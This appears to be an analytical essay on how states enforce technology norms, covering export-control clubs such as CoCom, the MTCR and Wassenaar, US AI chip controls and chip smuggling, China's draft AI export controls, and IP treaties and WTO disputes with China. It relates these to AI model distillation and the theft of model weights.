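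A law passed by Congress in 1990 made American punishment more predictable. It requires the president to bar foreign companies that trade in the regime's listed items from certain American contracts and export licences, usually for at least two years, unless he grants a waiver. The law largely spares a company if its government belongs to the regime and authorised the sale, or is prosecuting the company itself. This gives governments a reason to join the regime and enforce their own rules.

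US sanctions law got China to promise restraint, but the promise did not last long after the sanctions were lifted. In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan. It lifted them the next year, after Beijing promised to observe the regime's guidelines, then imposed new ones in 1993, again over missile technology for Pakistan.

Members have also bent the rules. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile that American officials thought the regime ruled out. Drones have weakened the regime more, because it treats large drones like missiles, although armies now use them much like aircraft. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Middle Eastern governments whose requests Washington had refused.

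American manufacturers lobbied for years for a change. In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat certain drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review drone requests much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an official who justified the change by saying that the United States should be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters reported that the change could open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

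No member voted on any of this. Close allies had asked Washington not to make the 2020 change, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, but they had nothing to threaten it with. When the Biden administration loosened its policy on missiles and space rockets in January 2025, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in Arms Control Today that other countries could now claim the same discretion to supply their own friends, including adversaries of the United States.

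The Nuclear Suppliers Group had already made an exception under American pressure. The group was formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities, which India does not. By 2008 the United States wanted India as a strategic partner and asked the group to exempt it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pushed for stricter conditions, then gave way. India did place more of its civilian reactors under inspection in return. But the group had waived its main rule, and China went on to sell Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that they were covered by a contract signed before it joined the group.

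### Wassenaar

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with Russia among its members and now has 42 members. It names no target country. Members agree by consensus on which items to list, but each decides for itself whether to license a listed item, and no member can veto another's sale. Lind and Mastanduno call it far looser than CoCom, essentially a forum for exchanging information.

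One of Wassenaar's most awkward failures happened without any member cheating. In December 2013 members agreed to control the tools for making, operating and delivering "intrusion software", code that gets past a computer's defences to take data or make the machine follow outside instructions. They wanted to keep these tools from people who would use them for cyberattacks or surveillance. Members left the intrusion software itself off the list, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. But researchers who find a security flaw often write such code to prove that the flaw is real, and explaining the code to a foreign software maker could count as exporting controlled know-how.

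In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed to put the wording into American law. Companies and researchers sent it many objections. Some feared that a researcher would have to wait for a licence before warning a foreign company about a flaw in its product, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the proposed language "overbroad, vague" and harmful to American cyber-defence companies. The government shelved the rule and renegotiated the wording with the other members, who in 2017 exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to cyberattacks. An American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

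The managerial account fits this case well. The members shared a purpose but had worded it badly, and they fixed the wording through discussion. A rule on distillation would be similarly hard to draft, since legitimate developers use the same technique as copiers.

Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to veto additions to the lists of the missile, nuclear and Wassenaar groups, according to a 2026 SIPRI paper. It has also obstructed new members, including Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members cannot expel Russia, because expulsion would need its own vote (WorldECR, 2024), and they cannot negotiate an end to the deadlock while Russia wants it to continue. Existing entries on the lists remain in force, but the lists fall behind as technology changes.

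When Russia blocks a new control discussed at Wassenaar, other members work around the veto by each adding it to their own national law. In September 2024 the United States encouraged this by waiving its licence requirement for certain new technologies when the buyer's country has equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced such rules, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. More states and the European Union followed in 2025. The controls taken from the blocked proposals include ones on quantum computers, chipmaking and 3D printing.

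This arrangement gives Russia no say and needs no new treaty, but someone has to keep the national lists aligned, and the United States has become less interested in doing so. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. SIPRI also worries that Washington and Beijing now trade away export controls in tariff negotiations, which makes it harder to persuade others that the controls are about security.

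### Threat, suppliers and a strong member

A shared threat seems to explain how much control over their exports the members were willing to give up. Under CoCom, governments that feared the Soviet army let their allies veto their companies' sales. In 1996, without that fear, many of the same governments agreed under Wassenaar to little more than telling one another what they had sold or refused to sell. Even under CoCom, they refused to let Washington extend the embargo to a gas pipeline they did not consider a military danger.

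Whether a refusal to sell matters depends on how many other suppliers there are. The CoCom countries made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland, the main alternative sources for some of it, cooperated informally. When the United States refused to sell large drones, China and Turkey could fill the orders, so American manufacturers lost business and buyers could still get the weapons.

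American leverage worked best on particular companies and governments with a lot to lose, such as Toshiba and Menem's Argentina. It worked less well on France, and nobody had similar leverage over the United States when it wanted an exception for India or for its own drones. A club that relies on its strongest member for enforcement cannot hold that member to the rules.

CoCom had all three advantages at once for most of its life, so its history cannot show how well a club would do with only one or two. I think fear of the Soviet Union mattered most, but I am judging from very few cases. Conditions today are less favourable in at least one respect. Lind and Mastanduno note that the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

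Export-control clubs suit goods that come from a few makers and have to cross a border, as advanced chips do. Distillers, who train a model on another model's answers, buy those answers over the internet, where customs officers cannot inspect them. A thief of model weights would also avoid the delay that slowed Soviet engineers, who had to learn to build and run the technology they obtained.

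## National export controls on AI chips and model weights

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips far beyond its borders, without a treaty or a multilateral group like CoCom. China has never accepted the restrictions, and Chinese buyers work hard to get around them. The chip controls are therefore a fairly direct test of how much one powerful government can enforce alone. The United States' one attempt to require export licenses for model weights ended before anyone had to comply.

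### Reaching foreign factories

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used to train AI models and has them made in Taiwan. Many go from there to customers elsewhere in Asia without ever entering the United States, but American export law reaches them through the foreign direct product rules. These rules cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, but usually the item must also be headed for a listed company or destination.

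In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all, on the Entity List. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed an American licence to supply them, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Taiwanese foundry that supplied them without one could lose its American machines, spare parts and customers.

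The threat works because very few firms can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

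Foreign governments have mostly accepted American export controls that apply to their companies. In the early 1980s European governments told their companies to ignore a similar American claim of authority over pipeline equipment, but in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines. They have not matched every American rule, and AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to compel them to do so. Foundries can also be deceived about who will use their chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a processor from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that Washington had cut off years earlier.

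### Rules made and unmade

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded to each round by designing slower chips that stayed under the new limits, the last of which was the H20. Since early 2025 the rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US Commerce Department did | Effect on China |
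|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lowered the performance limits and covered Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Extended chip licensing to most of the world and added closed model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
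| May 2025 | Dropped the January 2025 rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

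In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first rule to put model weights under licence. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips do in three months. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that weights freely available to the public were exempt. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a foreign direct product rule that extended American jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad. It also describes guidance to cloud companies on spotting customers who might train a controlled model in the United States and take the weights abroad.

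Companies were due to start complying with the US AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so nobody knows whether requiring a licence to export model weights would have made them harder to steal. The requirement would at least have made it a clear offence for a company to hand them over without a licence, and might have led developers to guard them better.

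The withdrawal also caused confusion about chips. The January rule had moved an older licence requirement covering Chinese-owned companies outside China into a different part of the regulations. According to Holland & Knight (2026), exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that, a year later, BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it did. This fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that unclear rules can lead to non-compliance, though the uncertainty also benefited any seller who chose not to check.

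BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse such sales, but now they weigh each application, provided that shipments to China and Macau stay below half of what the seller ships to American customers, an independent American laboratory tests the chips, and the buyer screens anyone who uses them remotely. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese-owned data centres outside China, so on paper a Chinese company could find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

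Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. This was generally legal until BIS issued a new rule on 16 November 2026. Data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify the end users. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), sellers also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary considers chips unusually likely to be diverted.

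Trade diplomacy explains some of these reversals. The November 2025 suspension was part of a truce with Beijing. When the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict one suspected smuggler, President Trump suggested the delay may have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump met Xi three days after the November 2026 rule came out. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the enforcement account, a punishment that Washington may trade away deters less than a fixed one, because Chinese buyers can hope to wait it out.

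### Smuggling

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker used a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer. The company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent many on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

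The manufacturer's auditors allegedly found thousands of non-working replica servers. The broker and an associate later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. The manager is a fugitive. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

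Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the other big case. It imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether chips have been re-exported.

Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled into China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were. He had learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. He also said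 Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and traced the leak to "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens because it goes against Nvidia's interest, but he gave no figure for its scale.

The fullest estimate comes from a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled total through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways and blended the results:

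- It added up publicly alleged diversions, discounted them for false or exaggerated reports, and scaled them up for cases nobody has found. The median was about 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume a typical seller handles, using journalists' interviews with dealers, and allowed for chips that bypass dealers. The median was about 700,000.

Both methods rest on guesses. The Justice Department's server case and Megaspeed make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. The first method also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI estimated at 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That range implies a true total between 1.25 and 10 times the detected one.

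An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated a similar median for 2024 alone, about 140,000 chips (CNAS (2025)). The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI modelled its grey-market method on that study. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Procurement records add small but well-documented cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

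A rough calculation shows why the trade continues. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a consignment bought for $100 million brings in a markup of at least $50 million before other costs. If one consignment in four is detected, the loss on detection has to exceed $200 million to make smuggling unprofitable on average. A long prison sentence may well deter an individual as much as a loss of that size, but only if American police can arrest them. Dealers in China run little risk, since selling the chips there is legal.

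### Partial enforcement

If the median estimate is right, smugglers have supplied China with many chips, but the controls have still kept it far short of what it would have bought openly. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so smugglers have to keep bringing in more, and each shipment involves invoices, warehouses and heavy crates. A supplier that becomes suspicious can stop selling. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track where chips end up.

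The same level of enforcement would be nearly useless for weights, because one successful theft is enough to defeat the control. A licence requirement for weights therefore restricts mainly honest exporters, and protecting the weights from thieves depends on the developer's own security.

Distillation weakens the chip controls in a different way, by saving computing power. Suppose a developer wants its model to learn from 5,000 hard problems with worked solutions. If the model solves one in fifty, it needs about 250,000 attempts, plus some way to recognise the good ones. A stronger model that solves most of them can supply the solutions in a few thousand answers, using its owner's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

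Developers that distill American models still need some chips. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that Chinese laboratories also do serious research of their own, so stopping distillation would only slow them. He considers an outright ban on distillation unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Chip controls and efforts to stop distillation also conflict to some extent, since the harder it is to get chips, the more a Chinese developer gains by distilling.

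### Delay and substitution

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

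China's production of AI chips is limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. SMIC, China's largest foundry, can probably make enough processors, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that it was on track to supply a large domestic market. But the processors need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms make only in small quantities. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* attributes part of the shortage to the controls, which keep EUV machines and other advanced tools from CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

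Critics reply that the controls give Chinese industry a reason to replace American suppliers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Chinese chips already run some popular models, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* predicts that more developers will design for them. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham cautions that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not say which one used its chips. The first stage needs by far the most computing power, and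 Chinese developers still tend to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The dispute depends on what China would have done without the controls. Beijing had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, seven years before the broad controls. When Washington let H20 sales resume in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which suggests that selling more would not have kept Chinese buyers dependent on American chips. The controls may also have taught Beijing not to rely on American goodwill.

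Controls on finished chips probably speed up substitution, since they send Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Controls on tools and memory slow it down by limiting what Huawei can make. So far the second effect has been larger. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030, so the controls seem more likely to delay China by several years than to stop it permanently. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping them, and criticised the plan to sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for export there.

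### China's draft controls

China has begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. It would also forbid exporting design technology for AI chips with stacked components. Exports of other listed technologies would need a licence.

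The Commerce Ministry said the changes target no country. It said one aim was to prevent the "improper proliferation" of technology, and it mentioned attackers who use AI to write malicious code, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

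| | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model weights | Licence under the January 2025 rule, now dropped | Ban or licence if the model contains listed technology |
| Published weights | Exempt under that rule | Exempt |
| Answers sold through an API | No licence, though some companies refuse Chinese customers | Outside the controls |
| Chips | Licence for advanced chips, tools and memory | Ban on exporting some design technology |

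The American rule is no longer in force, but if it had survived, the United States and China would have had similar laws on weights without negotiating. Each government could have blocked exports of its country's strongest closed models, and neither would have restricted published ones. That could have led to a modest shared expectation that governments license such exports and do not complain when others do, although Beijing does complain about American controls.

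Even matching laws would leave a gap, because export controls restrict only what leaves a country. A norm against copying would also have to restrict what comes in, so that China and the United States each acted against companies at home that held weights stolen from the other's developers. Neither country's export law does this. Malaysia and Singapore have come closest with chips. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and Singapore's inquiry concerns false statements to its own customs officers. Both depend on trade with the United States and China and have legitimate data-centre industries that a reputation for smuggling could ruin.

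China's draft is also shallow in Downs's sense, because it restricts military and government technology that Beijing was unlikely to share and exempts the published weights through which Chinese models mostly spread. If Beijing narrowed that exemption, its controls would probably do more to limit the spread of strong models than any American licence requirement for weights, but Chinese developers would lose their main way of winning users abroad.

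## Intellectual property treaties

Intellectual property (IP) law lets inventors, authors and companies stop other people from copying their work. States first promised to respect each other's IP in two nineteenth-century treaties that had no working enforcement. In 1994 they made most of those promises, along with stricter new ones, enforceable through World Trade Organization (WTO) trade sanctions. This history allows a rough comparison of how well norms hold with and without international enforcement. IP law also matters directly, because a developer whose model someone has copied would probably have to rely on it in court.

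### Paris and Berne

The Paris Convention of 1883 covers patents and trademarks, and the Berne Convention of 1886 covers copyright. Their central rule is that each member must treat people from other member countries as well as it treats its own citizens. The Paris Convention let governments decide how much protection to give. Brazil, a founding member, granted no patents on medicines from the 1970s to the 1990s, which the convention allowed because the policy applied equally to Brazilians and foreigners. The Berne Convention set a higher minimum level of protection.

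Later versions of the Paris and Berne conventions let a member take another to the International Court of Justice, but governments could opt out, and no member ever used the clause. Countries that gained from copying could also stay outside the treaties. For most of the nineteenth century, American publishers reprinted British novels without paying. The United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891 and joined Berne only in 1989, when it was already a major exporter of films, music and software.

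Members mostly complied with these treaties, but the treaties required little of them. By the 1980s, American, European and Japanese companies were complaining more about countries that had committed to too little than about violations.

### TRIPS and how a WTO case runs

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, took effect on 1 January 1995. It absorbed the main rules of Paris and Berne and added minimum standards, including 20-year patents in nearly every field and protection for trade secrets. Countries had to sign up to it to join the WTO, so governments that wanted to sell clothes and farm goods abroad accepted IP duties they would otherwise have refused. States made the rules deeper and enforceable at the same time, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

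TRIPS is weakest on everyday enforcement. A member must have courts and procedures that IP owners can use, but it doesn't have to spend any particular amount on them. *The Trips Enforcement Dispute* quotes two legal scholars who called this part the agreement's "Achilles' heel".

The TRIPS agreement also has managerial parts. Rich members had one year to adapt their laws, developing countries generally had until 2000, and the least developed had until 2006, since extended to 2034. Rich members must help poorer ones draft laws and train officials when asked. All members report their laws to a council, where other members can question them. China agreed to apply TRIPS as soon as it joined in 2001.

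A dispute runs in stages:

1. The complaining government asks the other for talks, which normally last up to 60 days.
2. If the talks fail, it can have a panel appointed, usually of three trade specialists. The accused government can delay this once but cannot prevent it.
3. The panel reports, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven.
4. The members adopt the final report unless all of them, including the winner, object.
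5. The loser gets a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months, to change its law.
6. If it does not, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs or withhold other trade benefits, up to the value of the trade it is losing.

The WTO rules on disputes and limits the sanctions, but the winning government imposes them. No member has yet used such sanctions over a breach of TRIPS. A violator that changes its law by the deadline also faces no penalty for the earlier years. Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, lists "temporary breaches" among the system's weaknesses and records that Chinese duties on American chicken lasted from 2010 to 2018 although China lost the case. A copied AI model might lose most of its commercial value in much less time.

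WTO appeals have been stuck since December 2019. Successive American administrations complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own past rulings as binding. From 2017 the United States refused to let members fill empty seats, until too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which stops members from adopting the panel's report. In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of judges for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

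In 2020, other WTO members set up a substitute appeals system, in which arbitrators hear appeals between governments that have joined. With Cambodia, it has 62 members, which account for 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China is a member, but the United States is not.

### Three disputes with China

The first dispute was about counterfeiting. In 2005 the United States, Japan and Switzerland used the transparency clause in TRIPS to ask China for details of its enforcement cases. China declined, and the United States filed a complaint in April 2007. It mainly challenged thresholds in Chinese criminal law that made copying a crime only above a certain scale, such as 500 copies of a DVD or about $7,000 worth of fake goods. The United States argued that dealers could safely stay below these thresholds.

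TRIPS requires criminal penalties for piracy "on a commercial scale". The panel took this to mean the usual scale of business for a given product in a given market, so 500 copies might meet the standard for one product but not for another. ASIL's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* explains that the United States supplied press articles and figures from police raids but no data on what was usual in Chinese markets. The United States therefore lost the claim it cared about most.

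The United States won two smaller claims against China at the WTO in 2009. China had denied copyright to works that its censors banned, and the panel found that it could ban a book and still stop others from copying it. Chinese customs officers could also auction seized fakes after removing the brand labels, which TRIPS does not normally allow. China amended its copyright law in February 2010 and its customs rules on 17 March, three days before the deadline, according to *China Tells WTO* (Mara, 2010). It did not have to change its criminal thresholds.

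In March 2018 the United States complained about China's rules on technology licences. A foreign company that licensed technology to a Chinese partner had to bear the cost if someone else sued the partner over the technology, and it did not own any improvements the partner made; the partner did. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the complaint also alleged that foreign patent owners could not stop a Chinese company from using their technology after a licence ended.

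No panel ever ruled on this. On 18 March 2019 China's cabinet deleted three of the disputed provisions with immediate effect (Yiu, *International Alignment*). In June the United States asked the panel to suspend its work, and China agreed. A panel's authority lapses after 12 months of suspension, so the case ended. By then the United States had also put tariffs on some $250 billion of Chinese goods. Cohen (2019), in *The TIER is Revised*, read the deletions and a foreign investment law passed three days earlier as a package meant to answer American concerns.

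The European Union brought the third dispute in February 2022, over patents that manufacturers have to use to make products such as 4G phones. When a patent owner and a phone maker cannot agree on a royalty, the owner may sue in several countries. In 2020 Chinese courts began ordering foreign owners to drop or avoid suits elsewhere, with fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day for disobeying. The EU argued that such orders deprived patents granted by other countries of their value.

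A panel reported in April 2025 that China had an unwritten policy of issuing the orders but rejected most of the EU's other claims. The EU appealed through the substitute scheme, and on 21 July the arbitrators largely reversed the panel. According to IPPT's *WTO Arbitration* (2026), they held that a member must not frustrate the way other members protect and enforce IP in their own territories. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objected in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) that this reading leaves governments too little room to set their own policies.

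ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'* (2026) reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued a notice on 23 September 2025 withdrawing its antisuit policy "to the extent that it ever existed". China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports no known new orders since the ruling, but says the notice did not turn up in ordinary searches of the court's website and describes implementation as partial. The European Commission is still monitoring Chinese courts, since an unwritten policy could return without announcement. The withdrawal may also have been a small concession, because the orders the EU complained about dated from 2020 and European courts had meanwhile begun issuing similar orders to protect their own proceedings.

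| Dispute | Complaint | Outcome | China's change | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting (US) | April 2007 | US won two claims of three | March 2010 | 35 months |
| Technology licences (US) | March 2018 | No ruling | March 2019 | 12 months |
| Foreign patent suits (EU) | February 2022 | EU won on appeal | September 2025 | 43 months |

China changed its rules fastest where the complaint came with large tariffs, although three cases are far too few to settle the point.

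Zhou found the same pattern of narrow compliance across China's record. By October 2021 other members had brought 34 matters against it, 27 of which were complete. Leaving aside disputes over anti-dumping and similar duties, Zhou identified one major failure, on film imports. China usually made the changes a ruling required and no others, and these often suited reforms its leaders already wanted. That looks like the selection effect operating inside a treaty. Still, some rulings demanded more than this, and China gave up export duties on rare earths, which it had considered strategic.

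The United States has a worse record on TRIPS in one respect. In 2000 a panel found that an American law broke the agreement by letting many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. In 2018 China pointed out that the United States had still not complied after 17 years, and called it the only member to ignore a TRIPS ruling (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018).

### Special 301 and tariffs

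In 1988 Congress told the US Trade Representative (USTR), who runs American trade policy, to review other countries' IP protection every year. The resulting Special 301 list ranks the countries it criticises. Those ranked worst can face an investigation and then tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. One government makes the rules, judges compliance and imposes the penalties, so this is a very pure form of decentralised enforcement.

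Before China joined the WTO, the United States pressured it with repeated threats. In 1992 China promised to join Berne and strengthen its patent law. In 1995 it signed an agreement on piracy just as tariffs on about $1 billion of goods were due to start. In 1996 it closed 15 factories that made pirated discs after the United States threatened tariffs on about $2 billion more. China kept the new laws but policed them less between threats.

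China's WTO membership was supposed to replace trade threats with litigation, but the US brought them back with its 2018 tariffs. USTR credits the tariffs with producing the "Phase One" trade agreement of January 2020, in which China made several promises, including stronger protection of trade secrets. That is probably partly right, although the US government has an interest in saying so because it imposed the tariffs. The EU imposed no comparable tariffs, but it filed its own WTO complaint about technology licensing in 2018 and benefited from the same changes in Chinese law.

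In September 2020 a WTO panel found the tariffs themselves inconsistent with GATT, as Baker McKenzie's *WTO panel issues report re* explains. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it had already disabled, and kept the tariffs.

### What raised protection

Economists have tried to separate the treaty's effect from the effects of pressure and each country's own interests. Juan Ginarte and Walter Park, in *Determinants of Patent Rights* (1997), scored the patent laws of 110 countries from 1960 to 1990, before TRIPS. Richer countries had stronger laws, which reflected how much research they did, how free their markets were and how open they were to trade. In Park's later update, the average score, on a scale of 0 to 5, rose from about 1.8 for 1960–1990 to 3.3 in 2005. China's rose from about 2.1 in 1995 to 4.1 in 2005, and half of that gain came before 2001.

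The scores rose too quickly and in too many countries after 1995 for domestic research alone to explain, so TRIPS and the pressure around it almost certainly caused much of the change in written law. The scores are much weaker evidence of whether police and courts applied that law.

Pressure on its own has a mixed record. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott judged in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994) that Section 301 cases, most of them unrelated to IP, at least partly achieved American aims about half the time. That is much better than the 14 percent Miller found for sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way, probably because governments are more willing to concede on commercial rules than on nuclear weapons.

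Yongmin Chen and Thitima Puttitanun's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries* (2005) studied 64 developing countries and found that intellectual property protection follows a U-shaped curve. Protection weakens as a poor country starts to develop, because its companies have become able to copy, and strengthens again once the country has enough inventors of its own. American copyright followed a similar path.

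China has become more technologically advanced in many industries, and its patent office has received more applications than any other since 2011. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that the maker of a camera app had competed unfairly with Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, by copying the structure and parameters of Douyin's AI model for turning faces into cartoons. A Chinese developer with a closed model might therefore want a rule that its government now resists, though companies that publish their weights have less reason to want one.

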